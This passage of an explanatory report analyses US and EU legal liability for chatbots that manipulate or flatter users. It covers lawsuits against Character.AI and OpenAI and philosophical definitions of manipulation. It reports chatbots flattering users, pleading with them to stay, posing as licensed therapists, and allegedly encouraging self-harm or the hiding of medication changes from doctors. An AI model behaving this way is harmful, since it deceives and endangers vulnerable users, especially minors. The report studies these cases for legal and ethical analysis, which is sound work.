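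The complaint also quotes Shazeer comparing the work to alchemy: "let's try this thing, and you know see what happens". This undermines the idea that the company controlled what its chatbots would say, but it also suggests that the company had little basis for promising they were safe. The FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If Kentucky's courts took the same approach, the chatbots' unpredictability would strengthen the case against the safety statements.

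The complaint mentions sycophancy only briefly. It cites Mitch Prinstein of the University of North Carolina, who told *60 Minutes* that AI's sycophantic design exploits children's vulnerabilities and keeps them engaged. The January version does not identify a reward or release test that produced this behaviour. Instead, it alleges that the design "intentionally deceives users" into thinking the chatbot is a real person.

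Kentucky may have pleaded intent for tactical reasons, since the statute does not require it for a deception claim. LEX 18's *Judge clears way for Kentucky AG's TikTok lawsuit to proceed* reports that, in the state's similar suit against TikTok, a judge found that Kentucky had presented sufficient facts to show that the company intentionally designed its platform to exploit young users' vulnerabilities. That decision only lets the case continue, and it came from a different county's court. A federal judge in Florida likewise refused to dismiss a deceptive-practices claim in the *Garcia* case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

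### Wilfulness and the bankruptcy

Kentucky asks for a civil penalty of $2,000 for each wilful violation, an injunction against further violations, and the surrender of profits. Only the penalty depends on wilfulness. The size of the penalty would also depend on how the court counts violations. If the court found one wilful violation for each of 10,000 Kentucky users, the penalty would be $20 million.

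The meaning of "wilful" can decide such a case. Oregon's consumer statute treats a violation as wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct broke the law, a standard close to negligence. If a Kentucky court instead required actual awareness, it would not penalise a company for emergent behaviour that nobody had noticed.

Kentucky tries to prove awareness through the founders' history. It alleges that they knew Google, their former employer, had held back similar chatbots over safety concerns, and that they left to release one faster. This is evidence that they knew of a general danger, much like Krueger's remark about OpenAI. User complaints would be better evidence because they concern the product itself. The unredacted version of the state's complaint describes a March 2025 email in which a user reported an abusive chatbot to the help centre, and says the company sent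 an automated reply.

Regulators can also make a company aware of a risk by warning it. In a December 2025 letter, 42 attorneys general, including Kentucky's, urged more than a dozen technology companies to strengthen their safeguards against sycophantic and delusional outputs. In a passage published by the Connecticut Attorney General's Office, they wrote that their support for innovation does not extend to using residents as "guinea pigs". A company that received the letter and changed nothing would find it harder to argue that later sycophantic outputs were accidental.

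Character.AI does not appear to have published a formal answer to the suit. It has repeatedly said that it prioritises users' safety. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that, before Kentucky sued, the company announced an end to open-ended chats for users under 18, a step it called more conservative than its peers' policies. Kentucky responds that minors can evade the restriction by giving a false birth date and that the company could reverse it at any time.

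Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, five days after Coleman filed the unredacted complaint. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that the company blamed legal expenses and the cost of computing power and staff, and that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. A lawyer for the states told the court they were negotiating a settlement.

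Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but The National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* explains that government enforcement is an exception. A state may still establish liability and obtain an injunction, though it cannot simply collect a money judgment. Character.AI's proposed order does not specify whether Kentucky's suit may continue. If the suit continues, wilfulness may matter less than it did in January, because the penalty would be hard to collect and the injunction does not depend on wilfulness.

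On 2 December the company announced two sales. Disney would pay $20 million for a technology licence. A new company, Smirks and Pangs, would buy the app and the business for $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The sales need a judge's approval, and the hearing is due on 7 December.

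Kentucky has asked for an injunction that would also bind successors, but the terms of a bankruptcy sale can limit what a buyer inherits. The National Law Review distinguishes inherited liability from a buyer's responsibility for its own conduct. If Smirks and Pangs runs the same models and they behave as alleged, it would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen this, because the states had publicly accused the company of such behaviour before Smirks and Pangs bought it.

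### Is "I'll miss you" a claim of fact?

A deception case begins with what a company or its product has represented. In its policy on food advertising, the FTC looks for a representation or omission "of fact". Some chatbot output clearly qualifies, such as claims that anyone can check against a contract or a register. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised testers that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me", but the company's privacy policy allows it to disclose chat transcripts in a sale. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number.

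The example app's claim that it will be lonely is different. Taken literally, it means that the software has a feeling. Most adults who use a companion app know they are talking to software and may hear the line as part of a performance, in which case the FTC would have trouble showing that it misled them. They might stay anyway, because the curiosity and anger that kept people writing in the farewell study do not require a false belief. Deception law is therefore a poor fit for this kind of manipulation, even when the manipulation works.

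The FTC has two ways to narrow the gap. First, under the 1983 statement, a company is liable if reasonable consumers understand a claim in more than one way and one of those meanings is false. Some users believe such claims. Kentucky cites reviews from Apple's app store as evidence that people took Character.AI's chatbots for humans, and alleges that the chatbots contradicted the on-screen disclaimer. Second, the FTC can judge the plea "I'll be lonely" from the viewpoint of the group it reaches. The complaint quotes the American Psychological Association's warning that adolescents may struggle to tell simulated empathy from human understanding. The plea is therefore a stronger basis for a deception case if the app targets teenagers.

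If a user has chosen a possessive character, its plea is fiction and, like a novel, does not deceive. But the FTC could argue that once the user stops playing and says goodnight, the app is using the story for a commercial purpose the user does not know about. The 1983 statement gives a similar example, a sales representative who misrepresents the purpose of the first contact with a customer. The analogy works best at stage three, when the managers keep the pleas to raise return. At stage one, the app has no hidden sales purpose unless the release test counts as one.

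Sellers may generally call their own products wonderful, but the example app praises the user's business plan, and the user may rely on that praise as advice. Under the 1983 statement, even an opinion can be deceptive if nobody honestly holds it, if it misrepresents its basis, or if the listener reasonably takes it to imply a fact. "Your plan is brilliant" implies that something has assessed the plan. If the app would have praised almost any plan because praise earns high ratings, that implication is false. An investigator could test this by submitting 100 plans of varying quality, including some certain to fail, and checking whether the app's verdict changes.

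Materiality also requires that the decision concern a product. Continuing to use or pay for an app that seems to give honest advice is such a decision, but quitting a job is not. The plea meets this element more easily because its whole effect is to keep someone using the product. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the plea was the weaker case.

### Would unfairness fit better?

Unfairness avoids the argument over facts, opinions and fiction, because it depends on injury. It therefore suits the overpraise better than the pleading.

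A user who loses a livelihood suffers substantial injury, provided the FTC can show that the praise contributed to the loss. Users also have difficulty avoiding flattery they do not recognise. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants judged the flattering and unflattering versions equally objective. The maker could argue that anyone can ask a friend or an accountant before resigning, which is a fair point about a single bad answer but less persuasive if the app has spent months earning the user's trust.

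The pleading faces two obstacles. The first is showing substantial harm. The FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness states that a small harm to many people can be substantial, and a million users who each stayed 26 seconds longer would together lose more than 7,000 hours a night. But the policy mainly concerns money, health and safety, and states that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so the FTC would need evidence of lost sleep, unwanted spending or dependence. The second obstacle is that adults can avoid a few extra minutes by closing the app, though children and people who have become dependent are less able to do so.

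The comparison of harms and benefits favours the FTC. The relevant benefit is what the pleas add, not the comfort a companion app may give lonely people, because at stage three the maker already has a version without pleas and could remove them while keeping that comfort. The two extra users in 100 who return benefit the maker, but their return benefits consumers only if those users are better off for coming back.

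A regulator would probably do best to bring both deception and unfairness claims. Deception covers the maker's advertising and any checkable falsehood from the app, while unfairness covers serious harm from flattery. Neither claim is likely to cover a minor harm, such as an adult going to bed ten minutes late.

### The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into how companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without first accusing anyone of breaking the law, it ordered seven companies to provide information: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. The answers could show whether a company rewarded keeping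 users and whether it ever checked for the side effects of doing so.

By early December 2026, the FTC appears not to have published its findings or announced a case based on them. CNA lists the US government among those investigating Character.AI but does not name the agency. The states have moved faster. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted that attorneys general would not wait for federal action and that their chatbot cases would increase sharply in 2026. Pennsylvania's suit followed in May. By October, 40 attorneys general had joined the bankruptcy case to demand protections for children in any sale, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026).

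## US tort law and the suits over chatbots

Regulators sue on behalf of the public, while people who say a chatbot injured them can sue for compensation under tort law. One lawsuit usually combines several claims, which require anything from a deliberate lie to no fault at all, so if nobody intended the chatbot to manipulate anyone, some claims fail and others survive. As of early December 2026, no American jury appears to have decided a case over a manipulative chatbot. The nearest precedent is a Los Angeles verdict of March 2026 against Meta and YouTube.

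### From fraud to strict liability

Fraud is the most demanding of these claims. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the speaker must know that a statement is false, or that they lack the basis they imply for it, and must want the listener to rely on it. A company rarely knows about a sentence its model wrote for one user, so fraud fits chatbot output poorly unless someone has studied what the chatbot tends to say.

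A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress requires extreme and outrageous conduct that causes severe distress. Despite the name, recklessness is enough.

Three other claims require only a lack of reasonable care. Negligence is the general claim, and negligent misrepresentation covers false information supplied carelessly. The *Restatement* has one misrepresentation rule for financial losses in business dealings and another for physical harm to someone who reasonably acts on the information. Failure to warn covers dangers a company should have told users about. Plaintiffs often plead it as strict liability too, but California limits the strict version to dangers known or knowable at the time, which brings it close to negligence.

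A strict design-defect claim concerns the product, not the maker's conduct. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, a seller is liable even if it took all possible care. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* limits design-defect claims to foreseeable risks. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced such a risk and leaving out that alternative made the product unsafe. California instead lets a plaintiff show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the design's risks outweigh its benefits. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's Supreme Court allowed juries to weigh those risks and benefits with hindsight and required the maker to justify its design. A company that could not have foreseen what its chatbot learned might therefore win under the *Restatement (Third)* and lose in California.

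Punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff, depend on the defendant's state of mind. The *Restatement (Second)* reserves them for defendants who acted with an evil motive or reckless indifference to others' rights. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of others' safety. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have been involved.

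### Garcia: a product, and perhaps speech

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had fallen in love with a Character.AI character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she made no finding about what caused the boy's death.

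*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog by a law professor who strongly disagrees with the ruling, goes through it claim by claim. Conway allowed the negligence claim because the company created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. She allowed the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because she found that the company's conduct was not outrageous and was not directed at Garcia herself. Neither surviving claim required Garcia to show that anyone wanted the character to behave as it did.

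Product liability law generally does not cover ideas or words, so the company argued that its app was not a product. Conway treated it as one only for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to the order as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Claims about missing age checks and reporting tools met that test.

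A chatbot's learned plea for the user to stay is harder to classify, because the sentence is expression but the reward that made it likely is a design choice. Goldman calls the distinction between expression and design illusory, since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He has a point about single sentences, but the distinction works better if the plaintiff compares thousands of replies from two versions of a model, because that evidence concerns the training rather than one message. Goldman also argues that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment forbids making them compulsory online. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites.

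Character.AI's main defence was free speech. Its motion, quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, argued that courts have long dismissed negligence and product claims against media companies over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. It also relied on its users' right to receive speech. Judge Conway let the company invoke that right but was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech "at this stage". *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026) overstates this as a ruling that the output was not speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory.

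According to Frances and colleagues, Garcia's lawyers cited cases in which speech needed an intention behind it to be protected. A company that denies fraud by saying nobody intended the chatbot's words will therefore find it harder to claim them as its own expression. It can avoid this conflict by relying on users' rights instead, because a reader may have a right to receive text whoever or whatever produced it.

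*Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) notes that Google and Character.AI settled with Garcia in January 2026. The companies did not disclose the terms or admit liability, according to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*. No higher court reviewed the case, and other courts can follow the ruling but do not have to.

### Raine: the design choices

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family find out, and offered to help him write a note. It pleads design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, and adds claims for wrongful death and unfair competition. It does not plead common-law fraud or intentional infliction of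 emotional distress.

The complaint calls the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". The choices it lists differ in how directly a person made them.

| What the complaint alleges | How the behaviour or gap arose |
|---|---|
| From May 2024, the Model Spec told ChatGPT not to "change or quit the conversation" about mental health | OpenAI wrote it down |
| In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from banned content to topics needing extra care | OpenAI wrote it down |
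| ChatGPT kept talking after OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm | OpenAI had a possible safeguard and did not use it |
| ChatGPT remembered personal details across conversations | Engineers built the feature |
| GPT-4o mirrored and affirmed users' emotions to excess | Training probably produced much of it |

OpenAI chose the written rules, but their purpose is disputed. The Raines allege in their complaint that the rules were meant to increase engagement. But in the same passage of the Model Spec, OpenAI told ChatGPT to encourage users to seek support and to provide crisis resources, so it may have wanted to avoid abandoning someone in distress. The Raines can still argue that the rules were dangerous, whatever their purpose. They point out that ChatGPT had refused to discuss self-harm under earlier guidelines and still refused some requests for copyrighted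 material, which is evidence of a feasible alternative.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI intentionally designed the heightened sycophancy, which is harder to support because OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged flattery. The April 2025 update known for sycophancy does not support the allegation, since it came out two weeks after Adam's death. A claim about sycophancy would be safer if it rested on how OpenAI trained and tested GPT-4o.

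Some of the best evidence in the complaint comes from testing. The complaint cites OpenAI's later report on GPT-5, in which GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 73.5 percent of the time in multi-turn tests. According to the complaint, GPT-4o had scored 100 percent in earlier single-question tests. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A jury would still need to know when OpenAI learned this.

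### Causation and misuse

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company also blamed improper and unforeseeable use, cited terms of use that forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm, and said Adam had suicidal thoughts before he started using it.

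The misuse defence looks weak because product law generally expects makers to guard against misuse they can foresee, and a company that forbids a use has evidently foreseen it. OpenAI had also written instructions for how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users.

Causation is a more serious obstacle. The Raines must prove that the design was a substantial factor in the death, though it need not be the only one. The 100 referrals help OpenAI here, but they also suggest that its system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued. Frances and colleagues expect companies to argue that heavy chatbot use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. Experts can rerun old conversations with a differently trained model and count the harmful replies, but they cannot test what would have happened to the person.

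A single conversation history can raise separate questions of causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions, and the two estates sued separately. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's case continue alongside her estate's. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the judge as reasoning that what caused her death is "not necessarily coextensive" with what caused his.

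The Raine case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, which puts related lawsuits before one judge. The proceeding began with twelve cases in February 2026, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. By 1 December there were 33 cases, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) identifies a central dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, the strict liability claims fail, but the plaintiffs can still sue for ordinary negligence. OpenAI has also told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026).

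### Why plaintiffs plead deliberate design

Negligence and strict liability do not require a deliberate choice to harm or manipulate anyone, yet most of the complaints allege deliberate design. One reason is that such allegations can support a claim for punitive damages. The Raines argue that OpenAI consciously disregarded the safety of minors, which would count as malice under California law if the definition's other requirements are met.

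Intent can also extend liability to a suicide. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a defendant who intentionally caused serious mental distress could be liable for a resulting suicide. A negligent defendant was liable only if the negligence had left the person unable to control the suicidal impulse. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, people who cause harm intentionally or recklessly are likewise liable for a wider range of consequences than those who are negligent. A family that can prove only negligence may therefore lose on causation.

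Some claims rely on a California criminal law that makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of the first eight families used this law to support negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety statute counts as evidence of negligence. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that three further suits from October 2026 combine claims of deliberate encouragement of suicide with claims of product liability and negligence. The families must therefore show that a person or a company, not just the chatbot, acted deliberately.

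The word "design" also helps plaintiffs against defences based on free speech and Section 230, because it directs attention to what the company built. But alleging intent is risky, because the company may try to prove that nobody wanted the behaviour, and because a finding of wilful harm can void its insurance under California law, leaving less money for the plaintiff. A careful plaintiff would plead deliberate choices about training, testing and release separately from any claim that the company intended the manipulation.

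### Wan: reassurance about medicine

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI in California on 27 October 2026. She had died of complications of epilepsy that February. Her parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her medication, hide this from her doctors and dismiss worrying symptoms, according to Business Standard. They also allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule for reducing the drug and so practised medicine without a licence, according to *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026).

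These facts would fit the *Restatement*'s rule on carelessly given information that leads to physical harm. Her parents would have to show that the advice was false, that OpenAI had not taken reasonable care and that their daughter reasonably relied on the advice. They would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to reassure her. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional care, which could make her reliance look less reasonable, but months of specific, confident guidance could make it look more reasonable.

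It is unclear whether sycophancy produced the advice. ChatGPT might have agreed with her because she wanted to take less medication, or it might have given anyone the same bad advice. A friendly style may also have reduced its accuracy, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmer models make more medical errors.

An expert could separate the first two explanations with a test from Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree*, an essay on an insurer's suit over legal advice from ChatGPT. The expert would describe the same illness and dose to the chatbot twice, adding in one version that the user hopes to stop the drug, and compare the answers. Then the expert would change a medical fact, such as the number of recent seizures. Advice that changes with the user's hope but not with the number of seizures would be evidence of sycophancy. The essay recommends repeating the test over whole conversations,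 because a system may pass on a single question but fail later in the conversation.

Whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice out of sycophancy or ignorance affects the fix more than the verdict, because the advice is dangerous either way. A company would fix sycophancy by changing rewards or training examples, and ignorance by improving the chatbot's medical knowledge or having it refer people to a doctor.

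OpenAI said that the case involved an older version of ChatGPT and that newer ones better recognise when someone needs urgent attention. In court, the newer versions might help to prove that a safer design was possible. Evidence law usually stops plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) California's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases.

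Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, makes a related claim in a suit filed in July 2026. He says that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeing a doctor about dizziness, and that he then suffered a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. Because he survived, he can testify about what he would have done without the advice, although a jury need not believe him.

### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a young woman known in court as Kaley, who had started using Instagram at nine. She described anxiety, suicidal thoughts and a distorted view of her body. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless scrolling and videos that play automatically. According to The Nation, they compared these features to the tricks of casino games. The jury awarded $6 million, half in compensation and half in punitive damages.

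The jury in the case covered by *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) found that the companies had designed their platforms negligently and had failed to warn users. The punitive award also required a finding of malice, oppression or fraud. The article describes a broader finding, that the platforms were defective products. But the judge in the coordinated social media cases had rejected the strict product liability claims in 2023 and allowed negligence to proceed, so the verdict does not establish that software is a product.

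Evidence of what the companies knew was central. According to The Nation, Kaley's lawyers borrowed from the tobacco cases, in which plaintiffs showed that companies knew of the harm, made their products addictive anyway and hid what they knew. Frances and colleagues report that the jury concluded that Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, knew their products were dangerous. The same evidence can support claims of negligence and failure to warn, as well as punitive damages.

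The trial judge upheld the verdict on 9 June. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* quotes her conclusion that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". For that reason, neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the claims. Meta said it expected an appeals court to overturn the ruling. In August it settled with a group of states over its effects on teenagers. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) suggest in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that this settlement may have encouraged eight states to sue OpenAI in October.

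### What carries over to learned behaviour

Negligence law applies well to chatbots. Just as Kaley did not have to prove that Meta wanted her to become ill, a chatbot user would not have to prove that anyone wanted the chatbot to plead. The design decision is harder to identify, however, because a learned plea is not a separate feature like endless scrolling. The plaintiff would have to point to the training reward, the choice of training examples, a missing test or the decision to release one version over another.

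Evidence of what a company knew also carries over, but a company can only know about learned behaviour if somebody has looked for it. If courts punished only companies with damaging test results, they would discourage testing. Negligence law limits that incentive, because failing to run an obvious test can itself count as negligence.

The judge's distinction between design and content is the part of Kaley's case that is hardest to apply to chatbots. Her lawyers could blame endless scrolling regardless of which posts it displayed, but a chatbot's plea affects the user through its words. A chatbot company therefore has a better argument than the defendants in Kaley's case that the plaintiff is attacking speech.

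A chatbot company's defence under Section 230 is weaker, because the model's replies are not content posted by someone else. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the defence as highly unlikely to succeed. It would be stronger if another user had created the character, although the model would still have written the replies.

Courts also disagree about which injuries count. Kaley recovered for psychological harm in California. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings in December 2025 because it read the state's product liability law as requiring physical injury.

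### The example app

Suppose the app's nightly pleas make a user with bipolar disorder lose so much sleep that she becomes manic and needs hospital treatment. The table covers whether the maker is sufficiently at fault for each claim, leaving causation aside.

| Claim | Stage one: nobody has noticed | Stage two: research has made it foreseeable | Stage three: a test has shown it and managers keep it |
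|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | No | No | Possible if managers know users believe the claim of loneliness |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | No | Unlikely | Doubtful, since the test measured return and not distress |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Weak | Arguable | Arguable |
| Negligence | Depends on whether a careful maker would have read the transcripts | Strong | Very strong |
| Failure to warn | Weak if nobody could have known | Strong | Very strong |
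| Strict design defect | Possible in California, weaker under the *Restatement (Third)* | Possible | Possible, with a tested alternative |
| Punitive damages | No | Unlikely | Possible if managers also knew of a serious danger |

The maker's decision at stage three is deliberate, but it learned from its test only that pleas bring users back. Conscious disregard of safety requires awareness of a probable danger, so a plaintiff seeking punitive damages would need more evidence, such as complaints from users who could not sleep. The test is more useful for the design-defect claim because the maker has already run a version without pleas, so an alternative design plainly exists, and the maker would lose few returning users by adopting it.

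Causation is hard to prove even with that evidence. A chatbot's claims of hurt delayed people only briefly in the De Freitas experiment, so the user would need her own chat logs and medical records to show that the app kept her awake for much longer. Against a failure-to-warn claim, a maker could argue that a warning would have changed nothing, citing Cheng and colleagues' finding that people told that advice came from an AI were no less affected by its flattery. A warning that mentioned pleading and lost sleep might work better, and it could also reach the user's family.

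A suit over the overpraise would need a different claim, because a user who quits a job suffers financial loss, which negligence and product liability usually do not cover without an injury or damaged property. Negligent misrepresentation does cover such losses in business dealings, so the user might argue that the app carelessly gave false guidance about a business plan. The maker would reply that "brilliant" is an opinion and that nobody should rely on a companion app for business advice. At stages two and three, research on flattery makes carelessness easier to prove, but the maker could still raise both objections.

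Frances and colleagues doubt that undue influence, a doctrine courts use mainly to set aside gifts and contracts, will help, even though it might seem closer to manipulation. The influencer must benefit, and they can't see what a chatbot would gain. The example app's maker does benefit when the pleas bring users back the next day, but few people would say that a request for five more minutes had overpowered their will.

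### Liability without fault in the EU

American courts still disagree over whether software is a product, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly treats it as one, including AI systems. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault, and courts can order companies to disclose evidence or presume a defect or causation in some cases. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Damage can include medically recognised harm to psychological health, so the user in hospital could claim if she proved the causal link, but the user who lost a salary could not claim for that loss alone. The maker's knowledge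 at each stage would not matter, although it may have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time made the defect impossible to discover. The example app's maker could hardly rely on that defence, since anyone can find the pleas by reading a sample of goodbyes.

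## Proposals for judging a system that nobody meant to manipulate

Product liability can apply without intent because it is based on an injury, but a chatbot can steer people without injuring them. A rule against manipulation itself must define it, and scholars disagree about whether manipulation can exist without a manipulator. Their proposals are easiest to compare by applying them to one exchange, in which a user of the example app types that it is time for bed and the app answers, "I'll be so lonely. Can't you stay a few more minutes?"

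### Keeping intent in the definition

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defend the best-known definition of manipulation. As Carroll and colleagues quote them, manipulation means "intentionally and covertly influencing" a person's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

The argument for requiring intent is that people resent manipulation because they feel used when they discover that someone has been secretly steering them. The weather, tiredness and the layout of a street also shape decisions without anyone noticing, but nobody feels used by them. Accidental influence can do just as much harm as manipulation, but it is a different wrong, closer to selling a dangerous product, and it calls more for repair than for blame.

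Under this definition the plea is not manipulation at stage one, because nobody at the company meant to influence users with it. Stage three is harder, because users can see the plea. The philosopher Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can be open, and borrows the example of a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He tells her repeatedly that her parents will be "sick with fear", and she cancels the trip out of guilt, though she may see what he is doing. A defender of the definition can reply that this is pressure rather than manipulation, and that the plea is manipulation only if it hides something. The plea does hide why it is there, since the user sees a lonely companion but not the test result that persuaded the managers to keep it. So the plea probably is manipulation at stage three, even under this definition.

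The main objection is that the definition overlooks manipulation that emerges from an automated process. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) describes software that tests several web designs on visitors and automatically adopts the most successful one. The site's owner only wanted more sales, but the chosen design may be a dark pattern. The example app's release tests could spread pleading in much the same way.

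Calling unintended influence a different wrong from manipulation is reasonable if another rule covers it. Negligence law covers it once somebody is injured, but a user who merely goes to bed later than planned every night may have no claim for manipulation or negligence.

### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

Klenk's own definition replaces secrecy with carelessness. Someone manipulates a person if they aim to make that person do, think or feel something and disregard whether their method shows the person any reasons for doing it. A politician who offers voters sound arguments only because they win votes would count, since he would switch to fear if it worked better. In later work Klenk calls this attitude indifference rather than carelessness, because manipulators often plan with great care.

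A trained chatbot has no obvious aim, so Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, looks at an influence's function, which is the effect that explains why the influence exists. The function of a hard-to-cancel subscription is to lock customers in. The function of a video recommender is to keep people watching, whatever its designers intended, and it doesn't check whether the next video gives the viewer a reason to watch.

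The plea can be manipulation from stage one under this definition. The version that pleaded more won the release test because more users came back, and the test did not measure whether the plea gave anyone a reason to stay. But Klenk excludes accidental influence. If the app had copied its pleas from novels, and they had made no difference to ratings or to the choice of version, they would have no such function. Whether the plea is manipulation therefore depends on how it got into the app.

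Klenk also suggests comparing the method a system used with the one it would have used to reveal reasons. Suppose the user had earlier asked for help with a job interview the next morning. The app could have answered, "You wanted to practise for tomorrow. Shall we do that before you go?" This might keep the user just as long, but it points to a reason to stay that the user already has. The claim of loneliness also offers a reason, but it depends on a feeling the software probably doesn't have.

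Wording alone is a poor guide to whether a message is manipulative. Klenk notes that "you promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Laws that list techniques, like Washington's, therefore risk error if courts judge a message only by its wording.

In early 2024, Klenk treated chatbots tuned to influence their users as a possible future development. Chai had described one the year before, so the definition applied to real products sooner than Klenk expected.

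The weakness of Klenk's definition is its breadth. He accepts that it counts parents as manipulating small children, and that it may count officials who nudge the public. He suspects that manipulation is often permissible, so a legislature that based a ban on his definition would need a second test for which manipulation is wrong. Klenk rejects a rival theory partly because it might condemn dressing up for a job interview. Yet a candidate who wears a suit simply because suits impress employers seems to meet his own definition, unless the suit counts as showing that the candidate takes the job seriously. He calls the risk of classifying too many AI systems as manipulative a key challenge.

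### What the system is organised to bring about

Carroll and colleagues examine the system rather than its designers' motives. They set out four properties that a definition of manipulation might include, without settling on one definition. Each property can be checked to see whether it leaves room for the defense that nobody meant to manipulate.

| Property | How to check it for the plea | What makes this difficult |
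|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Trace whether the reward depends on changing what the user does: the plea brings the user back, and the return raises the reward | An app may also plead because its training texts contain pleading |
| Intent | See whether the app changes its approach to keep its hold on the user | Researchers have no agreed method |
| Covertness | Ask users whether they know why the app pleads | People tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, and even designers may not know |
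| Harm | Compare users with how they would have fared without the plea | People change anyway, so the comparison needs a baseline |

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) adapts definitions of intent from criminal law. Under the simplest one, as Carroll and colleagues summarise it, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

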